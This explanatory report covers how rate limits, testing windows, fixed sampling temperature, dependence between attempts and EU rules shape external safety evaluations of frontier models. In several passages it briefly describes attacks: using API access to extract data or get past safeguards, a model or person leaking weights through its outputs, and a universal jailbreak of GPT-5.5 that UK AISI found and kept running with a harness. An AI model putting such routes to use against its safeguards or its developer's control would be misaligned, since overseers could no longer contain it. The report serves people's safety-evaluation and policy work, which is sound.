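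Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have, at minimum, an API "with permissive rate limits" and enough computing power for parallel runs and repeats. They don't say what rate counts as "permissive", but the formula can be used to calculate the rate a given test needs. An auditor who needs 1,000 attempts at each of 100 tasks within a week, with 20,000 tokens per attempt, needs about 200,000 tokens a minute. If debugging takes two of the seven days, the auditor needs about 278,000.

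The paper estimates that a basic audit, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. One of its sample conclusions for such an audit is that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new cyberattacks. A reader would also need to know the rate limit, because three uninterrupted weeks at 80,000 tokens a minute allow about 1,200 attempts at each of the 100 tasks in the example, but only 120 at 8,000 tokens a minute.

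### Why providers set limits, and which reasons apply to evaluators

OpenAI says its limits protect against abuse, share access fairly among customers, and keep the load on its servers manageable. Anthropic also cites misuse and capacity, and adds that limits reduce accidental overspending.

A developer's computing capacity is limited, but a few evaluators would use little of it once a model is on general sale. The 200,000 tokens a minute in the example above are 0.5% of what OpenAI's highest tier allows a single customer for Astra. Before release, a developer may be running the new model on far fewer machines, so the same request could be harder to meet. A short window also saves the developer staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that employees have to oversee the testing, and that a long evaluation may delay the release. They add that a long evaluation also has a disadvantage for the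 evaluator, because a model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version differs from the released one.

The argument from abuse is much weaker for an evaluator whose identity the company has checked and who has signed a contract. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could still misuse a version of the model without safeguards, and that a careless one could leak ways around the safeguards. They recommend confidentiality agreements, records of what each person does, and accounts that expire automatically. These measures address the risk more directly than a low token limit does.

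A cap on volume can also slow attempts to copy a model, because training a copy takes large numbers of outputs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which people used API access to work out properties of a model, extract its training data, find ways past its safeguards, or train another model on its outputs. An evaluator's 2 billion tokens of answers could be valuable to a competitor, so a developer has good reason to ask how the evaluator will store them. But a contract can forbid using the answers for training, and an evaluator that broke it would lose its access and reputation.

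Protecting the weights is a poor reason to restrict an evaluator who sees only text, because the weights stay on the developer's servers however many prompts the evaluator sends. Charnock and colleagues describe attacks that recover a model's size or some of its internal values, but these mostly rely on deeper access, such as access to token probabilities or the model's internal activity. A developer worried about these attacks could withhold that access and still offer a higher rate limit.

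Goyal and colleagues used simulated audits to test how far such a trade can work. In one, they estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people. Extra queries and a larger analysis program improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internals did. In another, they tried to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and access to the internals was decisive. Neither audit involved searching for rare successes, where a higher rate limit would directly help.

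### Suspended accounts and protected access

Providers' terms of use generally allow them to suspend accounts that send prohibited requests. An evaluator who checks whether a model will help with a biological weapon has to send such requests deliberately, and repeated sampling means sending each one hundreds of times. In the example week, the evaluator would send 40,000 hazardous prompts. An automated monitor may not be able to distinguish this traffic from that of an attacker who keeps trying until the safeguards fail.

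An evaluator whose account is suspended can't make any attempts, but the testing window keeps running. If restoring the account takes three days, the evaluator in the example loses 173 of the 403 attempts per task. The risk of suspension may also influence which tests people run. A group that depends on one account for all its research has a reason to avoid the most dangerous subjects or to stop after a few attempts.

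Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are promises by governments and developers to protect good-faith safety research and auditing. The protection would apply only to auditors who follow established good practice, and it should not remove anyone's liability for real harm. To work for repeated testing, a safe harbour would have to cover the number of prompts as well as their content, because an automated system may still block the five-hundredth repetition of a hazardous question that an auditor has permission to ask.

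They also want access agreements to state what auditors may do and when a company may restrict or withdraw access. If the two sides disagree, an independent mediator should settle the dispute quickly enough to avoid delaying the audit, which means within hours if the testing window is one week.

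## When the interface fixes temperature and other decoding settings

Even an evaluator with a high rate limit may be unable to choose how the model samples its tokens, because some providers have removed the settings that control this. Those settings affect how useful each extra attempt is.

### How the software draws a token

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature, T, and turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

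probability of a token = e^(score / T) / sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| B | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

The lower temperature exaggerates the differences between the scores.

Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p starts with the most likely token and adds the next most likely ones until their probabilities reach a chosen total. (The k and p in these names are unrelated to the k in pass@k and to p, the per-attempt success probability.) At T = 1 with top-p set to 0.9, A and B together reach 91%, so the software drops C. If every correct answer starts with C, the model can no longer solve the task in any number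 of attempts, whereas a low temperature only makes C rarer.

### Why the best temperature depends on the number of attempts

Suppose a correct answer starts with A on half of the tasks and C on the other half, and the model always gets the rest of the answer right. The table shows the share of tasks the model solves at least once.

| Temperature | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
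| 0.5 | 44% | 57% | 90% |
| 1 | 38% | 81% | over 99.9% |

The lower temperature is better for one attempt and the higher one for ten, even though the better temperature for each task stays the same. Jeong (2026) explains in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that on any one task, the temperature with the highest success probability p is best for every number of attempts k. The best temperature for a whole set changes as k grows because the easy tasks are soon solved at either setting, and the result then depends on the hard ones. Hard tasks often do better at a higher temperature, but not always. Jeong constructs a set of tasks for which the best temperature falls from 1 towards 0.42 as k grows.

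Jeong reports that in Chen and colleagues' 2021 tests of Codex, the best temperature for one model was near 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

In *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, Helcig and Jaggi (2026) measured both sides of the trade-off on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They used LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in its answer in any order instead of from left to right.

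| Temperature | Average success of one attempt | Solved by at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 53.4% | 63.2% |
| 1.5 | 52.0% | 73.1% |
| 2.0 | 47.8% | 79.9% |
| 2.5 | 41.3% | 81.3% |
| 3.0 | 16.7% | 62.8% |

Up to a temperature of 2.5, the extra variety more than made up for the less accurate attempts. At 3.0, so few attempts were correct that variety no longer helped.

An evaluator who controls the temperature can also use several values. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, ran four small Qwen3 models 1,024 times per problem at each of 12 temperatures. When they counted a problem as solved if a model solved it at any temperature, coverage rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points over a single temperature, but this took about 12 times as many attempts. In a fairer comparison on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition,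 they gave one model 13,312 attempts at a single temperature. After they excluded lucky guesses, the model solved no new problems beyond those it had solved in 1,024 attempts, while mixing temperatures solved two more.

Two problems are weak evidence, because chance alone can make a hard problem look solvable at only one temperature. In one example, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and never at 0.9. If the chance of success per attempt were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, the model would still fail all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 about one time in seven.

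In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) compared the strategies with equal numbers of attempts. They tested four open models, typically making 1,500 attempts per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, p either fell steadily as the temperature rose, or rose to a single peak and then fell. The best possible mix of temperatures was about 10% better than each fixed temperature for at least some values of k. Most of that advantage disappeared when the single temperature could change with k.

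Orly and colleagues also found that the choice of temperature matters mainly on tasks where p is close to 1/k. For 1,000 attempts, their formula gives a range for p of about 0.02% to 0.3%. At any reasonable temperature, the model will solve much easier tasks and fail much harder ones. Evaluators can therefore choose a temperature for their budget without knowing exactly how hard their tasks are.

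These results suggest that a sensible fixed temperature reduces measured coverage by perhaps a tenth. A badly chosen one reduces it more, as the LLaDA results show, and the loss on a single dangerous task can be far larger than the average. None of these experiments used a frontier model.

### Which settings an evaluator can still change

Anthropic has restricted these settings in stages. In October 2025, it told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. By June 2026, OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many developers' models, listed temperature, top-p and top-k as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, also from June 2026, reports the same removal for Claude Sonnet 5. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Migration guide* described Claude Opus 5 as having the same features as Opus 4.8, with two exceptions unrelated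 to sampling. This gives no sign that the settings had returned, but doesn't rule it out.

Sources differ on what happens when a customer sends a temperature anyway. OpenRouter says that Opus 4.7 ignores it. *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developers' forum post that cites Anthropic's April 2026 guide, reports an error for any value other than the default. Both can be true if OpenRouter removes the setting before it forwards the request. An error is better for evaluators, because if the interface silently ignores the setting, someone comparing temperatures 0.2 and 1 will unknowingly test the same setting twice.

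Other providers have their own rules, which can differ between models. An evaluator can check whether a temperature setting works by asking the model 50 times at a low value and 50 times at a high one to name a town, then comparing the number of different answers. The evaluator can also check the seed, a number that some interfaces use to start the sequence of random draws. If the test software sends the same seed each time, the evaluator may pay for copies of one answer.

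Instead of the removed settings, recent Claude models have an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons, with levels that include "high", "xhigh" and "max". More reasoning can raise p, but it also makes each attempt longer and more expensive, so the setting works more like a token budget than a temperature.

Whether a fixed temperature distorts a test depends on which attacker the evaluator is concerned about. An attacker who uses the same interface has the same fixed settings, so the measured p is the relevant one. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the model's weights can choose any temperature, so a test at one fixed value may understate what they could get the model to do.

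### How many independent attempts 1,000 attempts are worth

*CarBoN* (2025) describes a method that fits the temperature to the number of attempts. It compares sampling at a low temperature to buying 100 lottery tickets with the same number. To put a figure on the waste, an evaluator can ask how many attempts at a better setting would give the same chance of success:

equivalent attempts = k × log(1 − p at the fixed setting) / log(1 − p at the better setting)

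On the tasks that need token C, 1,000 attempts at T = 0.5 are equivalent to only 170 at T = 1. When both probabilities are small, the formula gives approximately k times their ratio. An outside evaluator can't measure p at a setting the interface doesn't offer, but the developer can.

Those 1,000 attempts are still independent of one another, and the narrower sampling simply lowers p. Attempts are dependent when groups of them share something that varies between groups, such as a particular wording of the prompt or notes from an earlier run. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if attempts in the same group are no more alike than attempts in different groups and 1 if each group succeeds or fails as a whole. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, take a formula from survey research, where people in one household tend to give similar answers:

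effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, a group of 1,000 attempts measures the average success rate as precisely as 9.9 independent attempts would, and no group, however large, can match more than ten. This equivalence applies only to precision, so the smaller number can't replace k in the formula for pass@k. Dependence does also make pass@k lower than it would be for independent attempts with the same average success rate.

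An evaluator can measure the dependence between attempts by splitting them into batches. Suppose ten batches of 100 attempts at one task have an average success rate of 10%. If the attempts were independent, the batches' success rates would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the observed figure is 6 points, the variance is four times as large as expected, so the 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 250 independent ones. This estimate is rough because it uses only ten batches.

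Bay and Yearick applied this idea to five separate sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 maths problems. The correlation between attempts at the same problem (ρ) was about 0.0007, which makes 256 attempts equivalent to about 217 independent ones. Repeating the same prompt with the same settings was therefore close to independent sampling. When they pooled the problems, ρ rose to 0.40, because two attempts at an easy problem both tend to succeed. An evaluator who calculates ρ from pooled results could mistake differences in difficulty between problems for dependence between attempts.

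A model's repeated judgements of the same item can be very similar. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of an item by the same model carried as much information as between one and two independent ratings. Asking a model grader the same question again is therefore a poor way to catch its mistakes.

The batch method doesn't work if every attempt fails, since all the batches then have the same result. The evaluator can instead look at how varied the wrong answers are:

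effective number of answers = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of each different answer)

If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and two others 10% each, the effective number of answers is 1.5. In the sessions that Bay and Yearick examined, 256 attempts typically gave about 13 effective answers. A number close to 1 among failed attempts means the model keeps making the same mistake, which is a good reason to try a different prompt. Long programs nearly always differ in their text, so an evaluator would have to group them by approach or by the tests they fail.

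### Pushing attempts apart

In a September 2026 study, Helcig and Jaggi tested a way to make attempts differ without raising the temperature. They used LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with a blank answer and fills in the positions over many steps. Their method, self-repulsion, runs ten attempts side by side. Before filling a position in one attempt, the software lowers each token's score according to how many of the other attempts already have that token in that position. Within each step, it processes the attempts one after another, so later attempts can avoid tokens just chosen in earlier ones.

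At temperature zero, the ten ordinary attempts at each of 600 GSM8K problems were identical, and they solved 73.0% of the problems. With self-repulsion, the average success rate of a single attempt fell to 69.7%, but at least one of the ten attempts was correct on 92.3% of problems.

The gain was largest on problems that the model had never solved. At a temperature of 0.6, ordinary sampling had failed in all 20 attempts on 61 problems, and ten attempts with self-repulsion solved an average of 54% of them. On problems that ordinary sampling solved more than 35% of the time, coverage didn't change. Selecting problems by their past failures exaggerates the gain somewhat, because new ordinary attempts would also have solved a few. This effect is probably small, because in the same study, going from 20 to 32 ordinary attempts solved only about a tenth of the remaining problems.

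Most of the gain came from a higher p on the hard problems. At the success rates Helcig and Jaggi measured, dependence between attempts could have added at most 1.9 percentage points of coverage on average, but the actual gain was 5.9. On MATH, self-repulsion raised p much less on the unsolved problems, and coverage of them rose by only 17 points.

An evaluator with black-box access can't use this method, because it changes the token scores while the model is generating text. The study also covers only two versions of one small model, on fairly easy tasks. Still, its results suggest where variety is most useful, and evaluators can add some from outside.

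### What an evaluator can vary from outside

The evaluator can reword the task, translate it, reorder the worked examples in the prompt, or give an agent different tools or instructions. This protects against a wording that happens not to work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of success with one of ten wordings of a task and none with the other nine. If the evaluator picks one wording at random and uses it for all 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 10%. With 100 attempts at each wording, it is 63%.

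Varying the prompt also changes what pass@k measures. The score then reflects the model's performance across the wordings the evaluator chose rather than on a single prompt, and another team's wordings might give a different result. Two models' scores are comparable only if both models received the same prompts in the same proportions. Publishing the results for each wording lets readers see whether one wording produced all the successes.

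The statistics depend on how wordings are assigned to attempts. If the software picks a wording at random before each attempt, the attempts are independent, p is the average over the wordings, and the usual formulas apply. If the evaluator picks a few wordings at random and makes a large batch of attempts with each, the batches are groups in Bay and Yearick's sense. With ten batches of 100 and ρ at 0.1, the 1,000 attempts estimate the average success rate over all possible wordings about as precisely as 92 independent attempts would.

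An outside evaluator can come closest to self-repulsion by showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different approach. Helcig and Jaggi tested a related method, in which LLaDA wrote five drafts in turn and the software steered each one away from the earlier drafts. At a strong setting, accuracy fell from 73.0% for the first draft to 58.7% for the fifth, although at least one draft was correct on 90% of problems. An evaluator who prompts this way should report the success rate of the whole sequence, because the attempts aren't independent.

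### Variation the evaluator does not control

Some of the variation between attempts comes from rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A provider's servers may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests they are handling. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

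Helcig and Jaggi compared methods within the same run to keep rounding noise out of their results. An outside evaluator doesn't control the servers, so a fixed seed or a temperature of zero may not reproduce a success that appeared once in 1,000 attempts. The evaluator should therefore save the full output of every attempt. Rounding noise is also a poor substitute for a higher temperature, because it mostly matters where the top tokens are almost equally likely.

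A change to the service during a test can do more damage. The provider may update the model, its safety filters or its default settings, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to monitor interfaces automatically. For example, OpenRouter's general setting for reasoning effort had no effect on Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when it began to affect them. An evaluator who ran the same code before and after that date could have seen scores change although the model was the same.

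The evaluator can repeat a few control tasks throughout the testing window to detect such changes. Tasks that the model solves about half the time work best. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 390 attempts before the change and 390 after it. A fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 4,700 in each period. A change to the safety filters may not affect ordinary tasks, so the controls should include some requests that the model sometimes refuses.

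The evaluator can also limit how much an update distorts the results by spreading the attempts at each task over the whole testing period. Someone who tests one harness in the first week and another in the second can't tell whether a difference comes from the harness or from an update. If the testing software alternates between the two harnesses, an update affects both about equally.

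## How external evaluators' budgets compare with developers', and what the rules require

Developers control the servers their models run on, so they can raise a rate limit, change the temperature or repeat a spoiled run without asking anyone. Outside evaluators get what the developer agrees to provide. Yet in published tests the two sides often make similar numbers of attempts. The developer's clearest advantages are time, choice of settings and access to many versions of the model.

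### Attempts per task in published tests

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected the attempt counts that developers reported for their leading models in 2025. OpenAI reported pass@12 for GPT-5 on cyber tests, Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic reported pass@5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long virology questions. For an earlier round of models, the institute recorded pass@30 on Anthropic's cyber challenges. It found no attempt counts for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud in the later round.

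The table compares these counts with UK AISI's ten runs in 2026 on the simulated network "The Last Ones". The last column gives the per-attempt success probability, p, at which a tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

| Tester and test | Attempts per task | p needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, virology | 5 | 45% |
| UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | 10 | 26% |
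| OpenAI, cyber tests | 12 | 22% |
| Anthropic, cyber challenges | 30 | 10% |
| Google DeepMind, cyber tests | 10 to 50 | 26% to 6% |

None of these tests would reliably reveal a task that the model completes once in a hundred attempts. On this evidence, developers didn't search for rare successes much more thoroughly than outside evaluators did.

The comparison is rough because a company that reports pass@12 may have made more than 12 attempts, and the tasks differ greatly in length. Some developers divided a fixed budget in more than one way. Google DeepMind's tests of machine-learning research used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, both about 32 hours in total. OpenAI reported some biology questions as a majority vote over 32 answers, which hides a correct answer that the model gives only rarely.

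Developers probably also have many results they don't publish. Reinforcement learning requires repeated attempts at each training problem, so a company that uses it has a record of how often the model solved each problem. To build a similar record, an outside evaluator has to pay for every attempt.

### Price, settings and model versions

After a model's release, an outside evaluator normally pays the list price for tokens, unless the developer gives a discount or free credit. The developer instead pays to run its own servers, which presumably costs less. Companies rarely publish that cost, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

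A moderate difference in price would produce a smaller difference in results. In Levi's fit to Brown and colleagues' data, the share of unsolved tasks was roughly proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power of −0.35. A developer that paid half as much per token could make twice as many attempts for the same money, which would lower its unsolved share by about a fifth. Ten times as many attempts would lower it by about 55%.

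Access to a version of the model without safeguards can greatly reduce the number of attempts evaluators need. Suppose a model could complete a hazardous task in 1% of attempts, but its safety training makes it refuse 99 requests out of 100. If the refusals are unrelated to whether the attempt would have worked, the measured success rate p is 0.01%, and evaluators need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. With a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, they need about 300, without any increase in quota.

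Companies differ in how much of this access they give. According to answers the Future of Life Institute collected in November 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had each given at least one outside evaluator a helpful-only or base model. The most Google DeepMind had given was a text interface to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters switched off, which doesn't undo refusals the model learned in training.

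Developers can also test every version of a model as training proceeds, while outsiders see a few snapshots. OpenAI gave evaluators of GPT-5 both early checkpoints and the final candidates for release. Testing several versions lets an evaluator notice changes but splits the sampling budget. An evaluator limited to 100 attempts per task, for example, can make only 50 with each of two versions. Pooling the results makes sense only if the versions behave alike, which is often what the evaluator is trying to find out.

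### The quotas companies report

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) included six survey questions about outside testing before release. Google DeepMind and xAI said evaluators had higher quotas than public or enterprise customers but still faced explicit caps, such as limits on requests per minute or tokens per day. Google DeepMind added that it set the quota according to the evaluator's needs and the type of test. Z.ai said it set no limits on the rate or volume of evaluators' queries. The published entries for Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention a quota.

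These are the companies' own statements, and none includes a number. The answers from Google DeepMind and xAI have almost the same wording, probably because both companies chose the same option on a form. Neither company specifies which public tier it is using for comparison. OpenAI's published tiers for GPT-6 Astra range from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute, so at a company with a similar range, the size of a quota above "the public's" could vary widely depending on the tier.

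Z.ai's answer is the most generous, but a quota matters less when a developer releases its model weights. Anyone can download the weights of Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.2, and make as many attempts as their hardware allows.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI had worked with a diverse set of outside testers. That diversity is a reason to expect a wider range of tests, but it doesn't show how many attempts each tester could make.

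### Testing windows

Companies are more open about time. A blogger who writes as miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, mostly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Among the more recent entries:

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
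| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

miclchen compiled the list with Claude's help, spot-checked it, and advises readers to consult the original documents, so a single entry may be wrong. Some of it agrees with other evidence. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest continuous access for an outside evaluator was between two and three weeks, which fits METR's three weeks with GPT-5. The list also covers only models for which someone disclosed a duration. Google DeepMind reported a longest window of three to five weeks and xAI one of more than five weeks, without naming the evaluators.

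Even an exact number of days can mislead. OpenAI's o3 system card gives 15 days for METR's work, while METR gives three weeks. The two figures agree if the card counts working days. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release but spent three of those weeks on its evaluation.

A shorter window reduces the number of attempts more than proportionally, because preparation takes about the same time however long the window is. The next table uses the earlier example of 100 tasks, 20,000 tokens per attempt and a limit of 80,000 output tokens a minute. It assumes the evaluator spends the first two days debugging and then runs the test day and night. The limit is hypothetical, since the published answers don't include the real ones.

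| Window | Attempts per task | 95% upper limit on p if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 58 | 5.0% |
| 7 days | 288 | 1.0% |
| 14 days | 691 | 0.43% |
| 21 days | 1,094 | 0.27% |
| 28 days (20 business days) | 1,498 | 0.20% |

The longest window is about nine times the length of the shortest but allows 26 times as many attempts.

Sometimes a testing window is too short to produce any result. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and a second version two days later. According to the system card, as miclchen quotes it, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop and decided not to give a formal assessment. A higher rate limit wouldn't have helped, because Apollo needed time to design the tests.

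Developers have months to test a model before release. OpenAI was already recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release. OpenAI employees were widely using GPT-5 internally before the outside safety tests were complete.

### Where outsiders have kept up

Some outside evaluators have matched or exceeded the effort that developers report. UK AISI tests leading models with large token budgets. It did ten runs on "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens each, and OpenAI reported a similar number of attempts, 12, for GPT-5's cyber tests. Epoch AI ran attempts worth more than $220,000 at list prices on one set of math problems, although it didn't say who paid.

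Outside evaluators can also make up for fewer attempts with better methods. In a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that works on many forbidden requests. Without the pattern, even a thousand attempts at each request might have failed. OpenAI says the experts used its coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that kept the pattern active over a long conversation, and that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

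Developers lose most of their advantages over external evaluators when the evaluators can download a model's weights. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per problem with Llama 3, far more than any of the tests in the table of published tests. They could do this because they ran the model themselves, with no quota and no end date for access.

An evaluator can also benefit from the developer's larger budget by asking for its internal results. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model in 2025, the company confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its own, according to Charnock and colleagues. A count of attempts and successes for each task would be more useful than this assurance. If the developer reported no successes in 10,000 attempts, the upper limit on p would be far lower than any an outsider could establish in a week. The outsider would still have to trust the count, but could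 inspect a random sample of saved runs for broken prompts, refusals and grading errors.

### The European code of practice

The European Union has gone further than most in specifying what evaluators should receive. Its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai aren't on the list.

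The text of that chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers sampling budgets in several appendices. Appendix 3.2 contains the rule on under-elicitation, which gives adapting rate limits and test-time computing power as examples. It also requires elicitation to at least match the abilities of people who might plausibly misuse the model in the scenario under study.

The code doesn't specify a budget for those people, but its definition of the groups that might try to steal a model suggests a possible scale: ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If a group like that spent a tenth of its money on tokens, it could pay for roughly 10,000 cyber runs at UK AISI's average of about $10 each, which a test with ten runs wouldn't match. Many people who might misuse a model have much less money, so the appropriate number of attempts depends on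 the scenario the company chooses.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should have enough computing budget for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower a score. The teams should also have access, where appropriate, to token probabilities and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The 20-business-day period is only an example, so a shorter test is not automatically a breach, but the company would need a good reason to consider it long enough.

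Appendix 3.5 extends these resources to independent outside evaluators. Signatories must appoint such evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without permission. This protects private test questions, but it may leave a developer unable to help trace a fault from its own records.

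Appendix 4.3, by contrast, gives signatories a reason to limit output. They must secure the interfaces that lead to the weights of unreleased models, and the code lists output rate limiting as one method. The concern is that someone, or the model itself, could leak the weights little by little through the model's answers.

A rough calculation suggests that a company could set a rate limit that allows thorough testing but makes it impractical to steal a model's parameters through its output. The example test of 1,000 attempts at each of 100 tasks in a week needs 200,000 output tokens a minute. If the vocabulary has about 131,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits of information, so four weeks of output at that rate could carry about 17 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An evaluator who used every token to steal parameters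 would therefore obtain less than 2% of the model.

### Industry's objections

Industry groups objected that the draft code required too much. One group argued that giving outsiders ample time, computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing practice, in which companies give a few chosen assessors access under strict conditions. It wanted the code to recognise other methods used after release, such as independent research and rewards for reporting flaws. Another group argued that outside assessment should be voluntary because the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing. It also considered the list of qualifications for internal evaluation teams too detailed.

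The objection correctly describes existing practice, since most of the testing windows above are shorter than 20 business days, but it is a weaker argument about what the practice should be. Testing after release can use the large quotas that paying customers now get and can involve many more people. But it usually has to be done with the product's safeguards in place, and it comes too late to influence the decision to release the model.

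The final code requires "adequate" access and lets companies weigh that access against security. It includes the exemptions for similar models and failed searches, and it keeps the outside evaluations and the computing budgets.

### The Commission's power to test models itself

The AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In July 2026, the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Its enforcement powers, including the power to request access to models, took effect on 2 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The new rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

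Under Article 2, when the Commission requests access to a model, it can set minimum requirements for throughput and latency (how quickly the model responds). The provider must not impose technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Access can include the model's weights and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's tests.

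With these powers, the Commission could calculate the tokens per minute that a test needs, as in the earlier example, and require that rate in a binding decision, whereas an ordinary evaluator can only ask for it. The Commission could also request control of the temperature setting where the public interface has removed it.

The rules don't set a minimum length for an evaluation. Risto Uuk, the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, criticised this gap in the draft. His *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) recommended periods that reflect the model's complexity and risk, with a right to extend them. The adopted Article 2 still leaves such conditions to each decision and doesn't specify who pays for the computing.

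Finding independent experts may also be difficult. The Commission must consider any contracts experts have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. Many of the groups with the most experience of testing unreleased models gained it through agreements with those companies. Uuk proposed a transitional period until August 2028 in which experts could come directly from AI companies, followed by stricter rules when more evaluators are available.

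These powers belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so METR or a university group can't use them to obtain a higher quota for its own research.

### Levels of access and standards for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues tried to make the code's word "appropriate" more precise by proposing three levels of access, matched to the standards of practice the code mentions.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use |
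|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant increases in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the results |

They place control over the sampling method in the grey-box category, along with token probabilities. An evaluator who can't change the temperature of an unreleased model therefore lacks something they associate with AL2. Their wider scheme covers time, but it doesn't treat the number of attempts as a separate kind of access. Two evaluators could both have AL1 access even if one can make a hundred times as many attempts as the other. Adding a guaranteed number of tokens per minute and per day to each level would fix this.

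AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, also does not specify how many attempts evaluators need. It sets minimum operating conditions, including "sufficient technical access" for the characteristics under test. miclchen also quotes it as stating that evaluations of substantially new systems often need at least 20 business days, the same figure as in the European code. Evaluators can cite these provisions when they negotiate with a developer, but they have to work out for themselves how many attempts are enough.

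The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers how evaluators should work once they have access. Under the guidance, evaluators should record the number of attempts, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the company that served the model. They should also use power analysis, a calculation of how much data a test needs to detect an effect of a given size, when deciding how many test questions to include. The guidance leaves detailed advice on agents to other documents, although tests of agents usually have the tightest budgets. It also leaves open whether a lower-budget version of an evaluation can count as good practice.

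UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises published advice on that problem from France's national institute for AI evaluation, a member of the network. The institute advises evaluators to identify the decision their work will inform, then start with light tests to see whether a deeper investigation is worthwhile. This saves money when the model succeeds often. If a model succeeds at a task on 30% of attempts, ten attempts will include at least one success about 97% of the time. If its success rate is 1%, all ten will fail about 90% of the time, so an evaluator looking for rare successes shouldn't stop because a light test found nothing.

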